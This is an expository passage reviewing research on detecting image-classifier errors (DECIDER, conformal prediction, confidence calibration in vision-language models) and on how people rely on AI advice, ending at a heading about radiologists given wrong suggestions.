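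The person also makes mistakes, and the classifier was right on 70 of the 100 images it handed over. If the person is right on 80% of them, they make 20 errors. Adding the classifier's 20 errors on the images it kept gives a total of 40, so the overall error rate is 4%, compared with 2.2% on the kept images alone. If the images that confuse the classifier are also hard for people, and the person gets fewer than 70% of them right, handing them over adds more errors than it removes.

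Researchers can use two measures to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. The first is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds, which also improves when the classifier is more accurate. The second is the AUC from the chest X-ray studies, which here is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. The AUC measures only the ranking, so if 95% of answers are correct, a detector that scores every answer 0.95 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

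### Why the top score misses confident errors

*ShiftGuard* (2026) tests a classifier with ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its top score averaged 0.981 on 1,000 images, but only 92.4% of its answers were correct. Overconfidence alone does not harm a failure detector, which only needs wrong answers to score lower than correct ones. The detector misses wrong answers that score as high as correct ones. A shortcut can cause both the error and the high score. For example, a network that recognises waterbirds by the water gives a land bird beside a lake a high score for "waterbird".

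Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, give a geometric reason why an image can look unlike the training images in many respects without getting a lower top score. One of their networks represents each image as an embedding of 768 numbers, which the top score reduces to a single number. Around any image, the top score changes fastest in one direction, and a small step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves the score almost unchanged. The embedding therefore holds information missing from the top score, but this argument doesn't show that the information helps to predict errors.

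### DECIDER: comparing a classifier with a debiased copy

*DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) looks for confident errors by comparing the classifier with a copy meant not to share its shortcuts. The language model GPT-3 first lists visible attributes of each class. For the Waterbirds dataset, the researchers asked it for 100 two-word phrases about features such as feet, beaks and plumage, so that the list would describe the birds and not the background. CLIP then turns each phrase into a text embedding.

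The copy has the same design as the original classifier and takes the output of the original's early layers as input. Its last layer produces an embedding $z$ that can be compared with CLIP's text embeddings. The copy computes the similarity between $z$ and each $e_k^c$, the embedding of phrase $k$ for class $c$. The logit for a class is the average of its similarities, or in another version the highest. Subramanyam and colleagues train the copy on the original labelled images, without labels for the individual attributes.

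For a new image, the detector compares the original's scores $p_c$ with the copy's scores $q_c$:

$$\text{disagreement} = -\sum_{c} p_c \log q_c$$

Suppose the original gives "waterbird" 0.95 and "land bird" 0.05. If the copy gives 0.90 and 0.10, the disagreement is 0.22. If the copy gives 0.10 and 0.90, it is 2.19, and the system flags the image. When both give each class 0.50, the disagreement is 0.69, so the measure also reflects ordinary uncertainty.

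The table compares DECIDER with the best of three simple measures: the highest class score, the entropy (how evenly the scores are spread over the classes) and the energy (a summary of the raw logits). The last number in each cell is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing.

| Test images | Main source of difficulty | Best simple score: errors flagged / correct answers passed / correlation | DECIDER: errors flagged / correct answers passed / correlation |
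|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background as a shortcut | 49% / 80% / 0.28 | 61% / 86% / 0.46 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Gender as a shortcut | 43% / 96% / 0.37 | 54% / 97% / 0.49 |
| Cats and dogs | Few cats in training | 43% / 92% / 0.34 | 58% / 96% / 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 classes | 69% / 81% / 0.51 | 79% / 75% / 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100, distorted | Blur, noise and similar | 78% / 62% / 0.38 | 84% / 55% / 0.40 |

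DECIDER was clearly better where the training data contained a shortcut or too few examples of a class. On the other two datasets, it mostly just flagged more images, both errors and correct answers. The table shows the better version of DECIDER for each dataset, but a developer would need labelled images to choose the version. On CelebA, the version that uses the highest similarity reached only 0.37, no better than the energy score.

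A larger difference between the training and test images could make the detector nearly useless. When Subramanyam and colleagues trained the classifier and the copy on sketches and tested them on photographs, one version of the detector flagged 98% of the errors but also 89% of the correct answers.

The method depends on GPT-3's list. Adding five attributes of the wrong class to each class in Waterbirds lowered the correlation from 0.45 to 0.34, and removing five lowered it to 0.33. Subramanyam and colleagues call the method robust because both correlations are above the best simple score's 0.28. But five is a small change to a list of around 100 phrases, and with five attributes removed, DECIDER flagged 49% of the errors, about the same share as the simple score did. A list for a rare disease could easily have larger gaps.

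Even with a good list, the copy may still learn shortcuts. It learns from the same biased photographs, so it could use water as a sign of "webbed feet". On Waterbirds, the copy did avoid some of the original's errors, with an accuracy of 82% compared with 75%. In that case, a developer might use the copy instead of the original.

The copy also has to resemble the original. When Subramanyam and colleagues replaced the copy with plain CLIP, the correlation fell to about zero. They suggest that CLIP's visual features differ too much from the classifier's for disagreement between the two models to indicate a failure. The copy also needed training on mixed and distorted images. Without it, the correlation on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.53 to 0.27, well below that of the simple scores.

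DECIDER can also suggest why the classifier failed. It reduces the weight of individual attributes until the copy's scores match those of the original classifier. For a cat that the classifier had labelled a dog, it reduced the weight of "thin whiskers". This shows one way to reproduce the mistake in the copy. Altering the whiskers in the photograph and testing the original classifier would give stronger evidence of the cause.

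### Whether elaborate detectors beat the top score

Many detectors instead check whether an image resembles the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. A common version measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the image's embedding lies from the centre of the nearest class, relative to the usual spread. This method suits cases such as a squirrel shown to a pet classifier that must label it as a cat or a dog. But detecting unusual images is a different task from detecting errors, because a classifier can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one.

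Ensembles instead use several networks trained from different random starting points. Disagreement between them is a warning that the answer may be wrong. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that needs less computation, runs one network many times with random parts switched off. But networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcut and so give the same wrong answer. This may be why an ensemble of five did worse than DECIDER on Waterbirds, CelebA and the cats and dogs.

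Researchers had mostly tested these families of methods separately, each with its own measure. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared them on the same classifiers and measured the selective risk averaged over all thresholds. They used six training datasets and tested on ordinary images, distorted images, familiar classes in unfamiliar forms, and entirely new classes. The table shows some results for a vision transformer, a common type of large network, and lower values are better.

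| Test images | Top score | Top score with Monte Carlo dropout | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 7.1% | 14.5% | 17.0% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 6.3% | 30.4% | 9.5% |
| Familiar classes, new subtypes | 10.5% | 10.8% | 15.9% |
| House numbers mixed with unrelated pictures | 5.3% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

None of the published alternatives beat the simple top score across all the tests. Out-of-distribution detection methods did best mainly when the images belonged to new classes. Dropout helped on some ordinary test images, but its results on the slides were far worse. This may be partly because the classifier became less accurate, which this measure also counts.

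Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding may have led earlier papers to underrate the top score. Accurate networks often produce scores so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, which erases their order. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using more precise numbers raised the AUC of the top score from 0.86 to 0.95.

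Rounding may have affected the DECIDER comparison too. With only two classes, the top score and entropy rank images identically, yet on Waterbirds the top score flagged 32% of the errors and entropy flagged 49%. The difference must come from rounding or where the threshold fell. Entropy is therefore the fairer baseline, and DECIDER outperformed it as well.

Later work has changed this conclusion only slightly. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) proposes a new detector but still treats the classifier's top score as the best general baseline. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) agrees that more elaborate scores rarely do better, and cites a test on medical images in which no score was consistently best.

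Shin and Kim tested 19 existing detectors on five networks and built their own, CANARY. It removes from each embedding the 512 directions in which the training images vary most, because the top score already reflects most of the information in those directions. It then measures how far the remainder lies from those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with the top score. CANARY matched or beat the top score in 382 of 385 comparisons on shifted images, but the gains were small. The average AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 on the network where the top score worked worst, and from 0.854 to 0.855 on one where the top score was already good.

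CANARY cannot detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. The choice of distance also matters. *ShiftGuard* added a different distance to the top score, and its error detection got worse.

These results are compatible with DECIDER's, because neither Jaeger and colleagues nor Shin and Kim tested on datasets built around a shortcut, where DECIDER gained most. A developer who suspects a shortcut has good reason to try a debiased copy. For blur and noise, the top score is hard to improve on.

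### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single answer, and the set is larger when the classifier is less certain. The developer chooses an error rate $\alpha$, say 10%, and the method promises that the set $C(X)$ will contain the true label $Y$ at least 90% of the time:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

"Coverage" here means the share of sets that contain the true label, not the share of images the system answers.

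*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way to build a prediction set. For each of $n$ labelled calibration images, the developer computes 1 minus the softmax score of the true class, so a high value means the classifier did badly. The developer sorts these values in ascending order and uses the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off $\hat{q}$. The set for a new image contains every class $y$ whose softmax score is at least $1-\hat{q}$.

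With 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.85, the set contains every class with a softmax score of at least 0.15. An image that scores 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.10 for "rabbit" gets the set "cat or dog".

The guarantee holds if the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images. Its value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the values are sorted from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% probability of falling within the lowest 90 places, in which case the set contains the true label. This is true even for a bad classifier, although a bad classifier produces large sets.

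It does require the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that nothing about its source makes a high or low value more likely. Distribution shift breaks this condition. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks to find tumours on tissue slides from three clinics. The target coverage held on new slides from those clinics but not on slides from two others. It also failed when only the proportion of slides with tumours changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage, but somebody has to label such images for every new site.

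Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average, so coverage can be too low for some groups of images. A calibration error of zero has the same weakness. In a test with seven skin conditions, the sets contained the true label as often as guaranteed overall, but more often than that for harmless moles and less often for melanoma. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a mixture of 90% ordinary and 10% distorted photographs. Standard sets reached 90% coverage overall but fell short on images where the classifier was unreliable. The paper's method improved coverage on those images without making the sets larger.

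Conformal prediction is also a poor substitute for a failure detector. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not apply separately to sets with a single label, so a user cannot assume that these sets are right 90% of the time. With only two classes, the set "benign or malignant" is always correct but gives a doctor no information.

### What people do with prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions with prediction sets. In the image task, participants saw a household object from an awkward angle for 0.22 seconds and chose one of 20 labels. One group of 50 had no help, another saw CLIP's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set. Both kinds of help included the true label about 94% of the time, but the conformal sets averaged only 1.7 labels.

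People given conformal sets were 0.8 standard deviations more accurate than people without help, and 0.5 standard deviations more accurate than people given three labels. Two similar text tasks gave the same ranking. The conformal sets and the three-label lists had nearly the same coverage, so the advantage must come from the conformal sets being smaller, the information in their varying size, or both.

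For bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, which CLIP often misclassified, people with sets did worse than people without help. Participants chose a label from the set 95% of the time, close to the average reliability of 94% that the experimenters had told them to expect, but they did not choose labels outside the set often enough for these objects.

The images in that experiment came from the same source as the calibration images. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues also included images distorted by severe blur, snow or frost in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024). They asked 600 people to label 16 ImageNet images each, choosing from 1,000 classes. On distorted images that were easy for the classifier, people who saw only its top answer were right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw a prediction set.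 The table shows people's accuracy on distorted images that were hard for the classifier.

| Average size of the prediction set | No help | Top answer | Ten likeliest answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The classifier's top answer was wrong for 19 of these 20 pictures, and people who saw it did worse than people without help. People did much better with prediction sets than with the other displays, but on the pictures with the largest sets they did no better than people without help. The sets contained the true label for 18 of the 20 pictures, so people often failed to find it among dozens of other labels.

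The sets may work less well in practice, because this high coverage depended partly on which pictures the experimenters selected. Across other selections of distorted images, coverage was around 80%, although the experimenters had set the method to achieve 95%.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital may also want to know whether a classifier's overall accuracy has dropped since last month. Labelling a sample of images is a reliable way to check but takes time, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. The simplest estimate is the classifier's average top score. For the classifier in *ShiftGuard*, this estimate would have been 98.1%, while the true accuracy was 92.4%.

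Another method estimates accuracy with a threshold. If the classifier is right on 95% of a labelled set, the developer picks the score that 95% of those images exceed. The estimated accuracy on new, unlabelled images is the share that exceed the same score. Subramanyam and colleagues use this rule to set DECIDER's threshold, so their published results show how well the method would have worked. On Waterbirds, where the true accuracy was 75%, the estimate would have been 84% using the top score, 73% using entropy and 74% using DECIDER.

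The estimate is right whenever the number of errors above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it. The entropy missed half the errors but still came within about two points, because it also flagged a similar number of correct answers. The top score and the entropy rank these images identically, yet their estimates differ by 11 points, which shows how sensitive the result is to the threshold. A sudden fall in the estimate is therefore a good reason to label a sample, but a steady estimate is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because confident errors, such as those a new scanner might cause, count as correct answers.

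### Confidence that vision-language models put into words

Written confidence ratings were too high in Dolphin and Knowles's study of skin photographs. *Know What You do Not Know* reports the same problem for GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on noisy, blurred and compressed images, with calibration getting worse as the distortion increased. These models are now several generations old.

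*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares the confidence a model states with the average probability it assigns to each piece of text in its answer. Developers can get this probability only if they have access to the model's internal numbers. Ferdous asked two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, to identify the dish in 100 food photographs from four options, then repeated the test with six kinds of image damage, such as glare and motion blur, at three strengths each.

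Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition. In very dark pictures its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while its stated confidence was still 0.87. SmolVLM rarely produced a usable confidence value.

The internal probability seemed to detect errors much better than stated confidence did. With strong motion blur, for example, its AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.57. But Qwen2-VL made only about seven errors on the blurred pictures, and only one on the undamaged photographs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The dark pictures are a firmer test because they produced 78 errors. On these, the internal probability had an AUC of only 0.62, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and its average fell by only 0.06.

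A threshold on either number would therefore have missed most of these errors. Ferdous recommends checking the brightness and quality of the image before it reaches the model. Tesla's system for detecting when its cameras cannot see is based on the same idea. Temperature scaling, which Ferdous tuned on undamaged photographs, increased the calibration error on the darkest photographs from 0.65 to 0.76.

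*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasoning a model writes out before stating its confidence made little difference to that confidence. The study compared stated confidence with and without access to the reasoning. A model could correct itself several times, arrive at a wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training meant to improve calibration sometimes made stated confidence even less dependent on the reasoning, and the usual calibration measures did not reveal this.

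*VL-Calibration* (2026) proposes training models to give one confidence score for what they recognise in the image and another for the reasoning that follows. The method estimates how much an answer depends on the image by altering the image and measuring how much the model's output changes. Users could use the separate scores to decide whether to take a better photograph or check the reasoning, provided each score falls when its step goes wrong.

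## Telling users where a recognition system fails

Developers who cannot yet fix a known failure can still tell users when it occurs. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such a notice a behaviour description. It states how a system performs on one group of images, for example that it confuses two bird species 80% of the time. Specification sheets contain similar information, but users have to remember it and work out which images it applies to. Cabrera and colleagues instead displayed each description beside the relevant images. They advise developers to keep descriptions few and short, because people begin to ignore warnings that appear constantly.

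### Fake reviews, satellite images and birds

To test the idea, Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They excluded 16 who failed an attention check or got almost everything wrong. Each participant did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or naming birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers along with behaviour descriptions.

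The researchers simulated the AI so that every participant would see the same number of errors. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items in one group where it was weak, and 1 of 5 in another. Participants read that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on 73% of the 30 items.

| Task | Groups on which the AI did badly | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone |
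|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, genuine or fake | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) |
| Satellite images, ten classes | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Birds, ten species | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher (0 to 16) |

Showing people the AI's answers without descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task. The bird task was the only one in which people with descriptions did better than both the AI and people working alone.

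These results are weaker evidence for behaviour descriptions than they seem. People who saw descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points. The descriptions may also have helped partly by correcting the claim of 90% accuracy.

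Cabrera and colleagues identify two ways descriptions helped. One is that they led people to overrule the AI where it was weak. This was clearest with the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse than people working alone, evidently because they accepted wrong answers about birds they could have told apart themselves. People who were also given a description no longer did worse than those working alone.

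People also seemed to rely more on the AI for items without a description. On the ordinary hotel reviews, the AI's answers alone raised accuracy by roughly 14 points, and adding the descriptions brought the gain to roughly 20. This may be because users trust the remaining answers more once they know where the errors are. In the night-image example, the user would then mistakenly overrule the AI on a smaller share of ordinary images. But the paper reports significant gains only over working alone, so the additional six points could be due to chance.

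The descriptions did not help people with the short or excited reviews. In a task with two possible answers, an AI that is right 20% of the time is useful, because the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer in both weak groups would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, but participants with descriptions got about 70%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know how to use the information. Participants working alone were right on only 56% of the reviews, so their own judgement was little help.

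With the satellite images, by contrast, people working alone labelled about 90% correctly, and those who saw the AI's answers corrected its mistakes on glaciers and golf courses without being told about them. Describing an AI's errors adds little when users already notice them.

### Choosing which failures to describe

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, build this condition into the search for failures. Most slice discovery methods look for groups of images on which the system is often wrong. Mozannar and colleagues look for groups on which people make the wrong choice between their own answer and the system's. For a group $N$, they calculate the gain from a rule such as "ignore the AI here":

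$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \big[\ell(y_i, d_i) - \ell(y_i, d_i')\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer for image $i$, $d_i$ is the answer people give now, and $d_i'$ is the answer they would give if they followed the rule. The loss $\ell$ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the system is right on 50 of 100 foggy images and people working alone are right on 70. If people currently follow the system on all 100, the rule adds 20 correct answers. If they already ignore it in fog, the rule adds none, even though the system fails just as often.

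To calculate the gain, the developer needs records of people doing the task both alone and with the system. A language model then describes each group in words, and users learn the rules in a short training session. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with a real AI that detected traffic lights in noisy street images. Training improved the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2%, compared with no training. It had no effect in a second experiment, where people answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help. In that experiment, showing people the recommendations without training made them less accurate.

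The traffic-light result matters because users had to apply what they had learned to new images. Cabrera and colleagues chose which images came with a description, so their participants never had to recognise when one applied. People are not always good at this. In an earlier study by Mozannar's group, participants had to work out the AI's weak regions from examples, and only half described them correctly. Those who did performed significantly better than the rest.

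### Warning lay users about a skin-lesion classifier

Developers often publish general warnings about a system's limitations instead of naming the groups on which it fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning on 418 people in the United Kingdom. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions with a classifier's output. The output consisted of a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the classifier, and a heat map. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. They could earn a bonus for good accuracy estimates. Before the task, they saw one of five introductions:

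| Introduction | Average trust in the 15 predictions |
|---|---|
| No example predictions | 66.8 |
| Two confident predictions | 69.8 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
| One confident and one unconfident prediction | 71.2 |
| The same two kinds of prediction, plus a warning that slight blurring, rotation or a change in brightness can greatly alter the output | 73.1 |

Trust was highest among the people who had read the warning, so disclosure did not lower trust. Their trust was about six points higher than that of the group shown no examples. This difference was statistically significant, but the warning may not have caused it, because the warned group had also seen two examples. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw a confident and an unconfident prediction but no warning, and there the difference was only two points and not significant.

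There is also no good evidence that the warning improved calibration. Ventura and colleagues measured how far each person's average ratings were from six benchmarks, such as the classifier's accuracy on the 15 cases that person saw. The group with the warning differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues count this as partial support for their hypothesis that disclosure improves calibration, but the support is weak if it depends on the benchmark.

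The images people saw seemed to affect their trust much more than the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues divided the images into five sets that differed in how well the classifier performed. On average, the set people saw explained 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the benchmarks, and the introduction explained another 3%. The researchers infer that people noticed how well the classifier was doing. But the benchmarks also differ between sets, so much of the 31% could reflect those differences rather than changes in trust. If everyone had reported a trust of 70, they would have been exactly right for a set with 70% accuracy and 20 points too low for one with 90%. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

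The study also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Participants were not told the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from, and the statistical models for this question did not give reliable estimates. The warning was also hard to use, because someone who knows that blur can change a prediction still doesn't know which of 15 sharp images to doubt.

### When the confidence score misleads

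Users who don't know a system's failure conditions often have only its confidence score to go by. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when that score is too high or too low. Participants were asked whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They made a first guess, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, then gave a final answer. The AI was simulated and always 70% accurate, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People without help got 65% of the photographs right.

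Li and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 126 people. All participants worked through ten practice photographs and then 30 that counted toward the results. In the second experiment, participants also learned whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and got feedback on their practice answers. In the table, "misuse" is the rate of switching to a wrong answer from the AI, and "disuse" is the rate of not switching to a right one.

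| Average confidence | Notice and feedback | Switched to the AI's answer | Misuse | Disuse | Accuracy gained over first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
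| 80% (too high) | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

When the AI's confidence score was ten points too high or too low, people lost about 40% of the benefit they got from a calibrated AI. Overconfidence led them to accept more wrong answers, and underconfidence led them to reject more right ones. Only about 27% of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem. Participants in the first experiment could hardly have done better, because they got no feedback. Even with feedback, ten photographs are far too few to notice a ten-point gap, since accuracy measured on ten images has a standard error of about 14 points.

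The notice and feedback raised the share of people who recognised the miscalibration to 75%, but did not make their answers significantly more accurate. People with the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although its accuracy was still 70%.

People told that the AI was overconfident and people told that it was underconfident behaved almost identically. The notices should have had opposite effects, since an underconfident AI is more accurate than its confidence scores indicate. Participants seem to have concluded only that something was wrong with the AI. The notices also didn't identify which photographs the AI tended to get wrong, so people had no way to be more selective about when to rely on it.

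*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people used a language model's advice to solve logic problems and estimate quantities in images. A permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer each reduced overreliance in some versions of the task. But they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the model.

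### How long distrust lasts

A system's confidence scores may be reliable most of the time but badly wrong for a short period, for example when a camera is dirty. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how such a period affects trust, using text questions instead of images. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they had won.

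In one group, the AI's confidence scores were a good guide throughout. A second group got ten questions with similarly reliable scores, then five that the AI answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. The second group bet an average of five cents, compared with about seven in the first group, and earned four cents per question instead of 5.2. Right answers with very low scores affected people's bets less, but earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per question.

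Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets, but three or more did. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five errors had relearned to judge when the AI was right almost as well as a group that had seen none, with 90% of their judgments correct compared with 92%. But they were still reluctant to bet on the AI, betting 5.3 cents compared with the other group's 6.8 cents.

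Distrust also spread to other types of questions. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics questions or only in trivia questions, bets fell by 0.9 cents on the affected type and by 0.5 cents on the other. A behaviour description might limit this spread by showing users which group is affected. That would be consistent with the extra reliance Cabrera and colleagues saw on ordinary items, but neither experiment tested it.

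The effect lasted for all 45 remaining questions, but the whole session took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer breaks between uses might weaken such reactions. Their participants also had only the score to judge by, because the researchers made up the questions. In an earlier version with real trivia, people looked up the answers.

### How people judge a system outside the laboratory

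People who use a recognition system in daily life usually have information besides its score. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 regular users of Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Most thought the app was right at least nine times out of ten, and they trusted it partly because of the laboratory's reputation. Many still checked individual answers before accepting them.

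Users commonly checked whether the bird was likely to be in the area, which is sound reasoning. Suppose a photograph fits a rare warbler nine times as well as a common one, but the common one is 50 times as numerous locally. The odds that it is the rare bird are 9 to 50, a probability of about 15%. However, Merlin can already account for location and season if the user enters them. A user who then discounts a rare bird because it is unlikely to be there counts the same evidence twice.

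Users also trusted the app less when a bird was hard for people to identify, such as one of the many small brown species that look alike to birdwatchers. Kim and colleagues could not test whether Merlin is also less accurate on these birds. Relying on human difficulty can mislead users, because the images that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for networks, as the test with pictures partly covered by stickers showed.

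Other checks depended less on guessing how the app works. Users compared the shape of the bill with reference photographs, looked for a bird the app had identified by its song, or asked more experienced birdwatchers. Some refused to record a bird they could not confirm. When Kim and colleagues asked about using Merlin to help a vet identify a sick bird, one participant worked out, without being told, that the app might fail because it had probably not been trained on sick birds.

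Three people who knew little about birds said they could not judge the app's accuracy. A description such as "often confuses these two warblers" would not enable them to overrule the app, but it could still be useful if it prompted them to ask someone who knows the difference. The interviews cannot show how well any of these checks work, because nobody compared the users' decisions with the true species. They also included only people who had kept using the app.

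The type of error matters to users as well. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, showed machine learning students and engineers the output of three networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 51%, 65% and 83% accuracy, then interviewed 15 of the participants. Several considered mistaking a cat for a dog a milder error than mistaking it for an aeroplane. One engineer said he could no longer trust a system after finding its first error. All 15 preferred the display that showed the three likeliest classes with their probabilities, although this preference doesn't show that the display led to better judgements.

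Participants saw only ten predictions for each combination of network and display, so they could not easily have told 51% from 65% accuracy by counting errors. They may have relied on plausibility instead. Heuer and Breiter suggest that absurd errors could serve as a warning that a system is unreliable. But plausible errors, such as mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole, can be more dangerous because users are less likely to notice them. To judge plausibility, users must also recognise what the image shows, which is easy with a cat but not with a skin lesion.

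### How experiments measure trust and reliance

A simple measure of reliance is how often people agree with the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that a high rate of agreement may just mean that people comply with whatever the system suggests. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Anna accepts 76 of the right answers and four of the wrong ones. Ben accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Both agree with the system 80 times, but Anna ends up with 92 correct answers and Ben with 68. Ben accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so he cannot tell them apart.

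Experimenters usually count accepting wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance. These counts can be misleading, because someone who sensibly follows an almost always correct system on every image also accepts all of its wrong advice, and so has an overreliance rate of 100%.

The disuse rates that Li and colleagues report, between 73% and 83%, also overstate how often people rejected correct advice they needed. The rates evidently include photographs on which the participant had already given the AI's correct answer and so had no reason to switch. If they counted only photographs on which the participant and the AI disagreed, they would be incompatible with the gains in accuracy. The differences between groups are still informative.

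Trust ratings can miss changes in how people use an AI's answers. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, the three groups switched to the AI's answer at rates ranging from 40% to 70%, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. Cabrera and colleagues found no effect of behaviour descriptions on ratings of trust or helpfulness in any task, even the bird task, where the descriptions changed people's answers about woodpeckers.

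It is also unclear what people are rating. In the skin-lesion study, trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants hardly distinguished between them. The study recorded no decisions that could show whether people would have followed the classifier. Kim and colleagues argue that when participants have nothing to lose, a rating measures confidence in a system rather than trust, because trust involves vulnerability.

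Bets give participants something to lose, but they do not measure trust in the system alone, because participants in the betting game bet on their own judgement of each answer. Someone certain that the AI was wrong would bet a lot, and a small bet could reflect self-doubt.

Most of these experiments recruited people through websites that pay for online tasks. Such participants suit a study of consumer skin apps, whose users are also mostly lay people, but are less suitable for studying tasks that experts normally do. Cabrera and colleagues point out that professionals may notice failures more often or attend less to descriptions, and that people may be more cautious when errors have serious consequences. Their participants earned two dollars for a 15-minute task, with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to spend extra time checking a doubtful image. A description that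 did not help them might still help someone responsible for a patient. However, professionals may have too little time to check doubtful images, and a laboratory task without interruptions or deadlines cannot show how they would use a description at work.

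## Radiologists who are given wrong suggestions

Several research groups have shown radiologists wrong suggestions to test whether they overrule a system that contradicts what they see. One might expect them to, since they have years of training and answer for their patients.

### Twelve wrong suggestions among 40 mammograms

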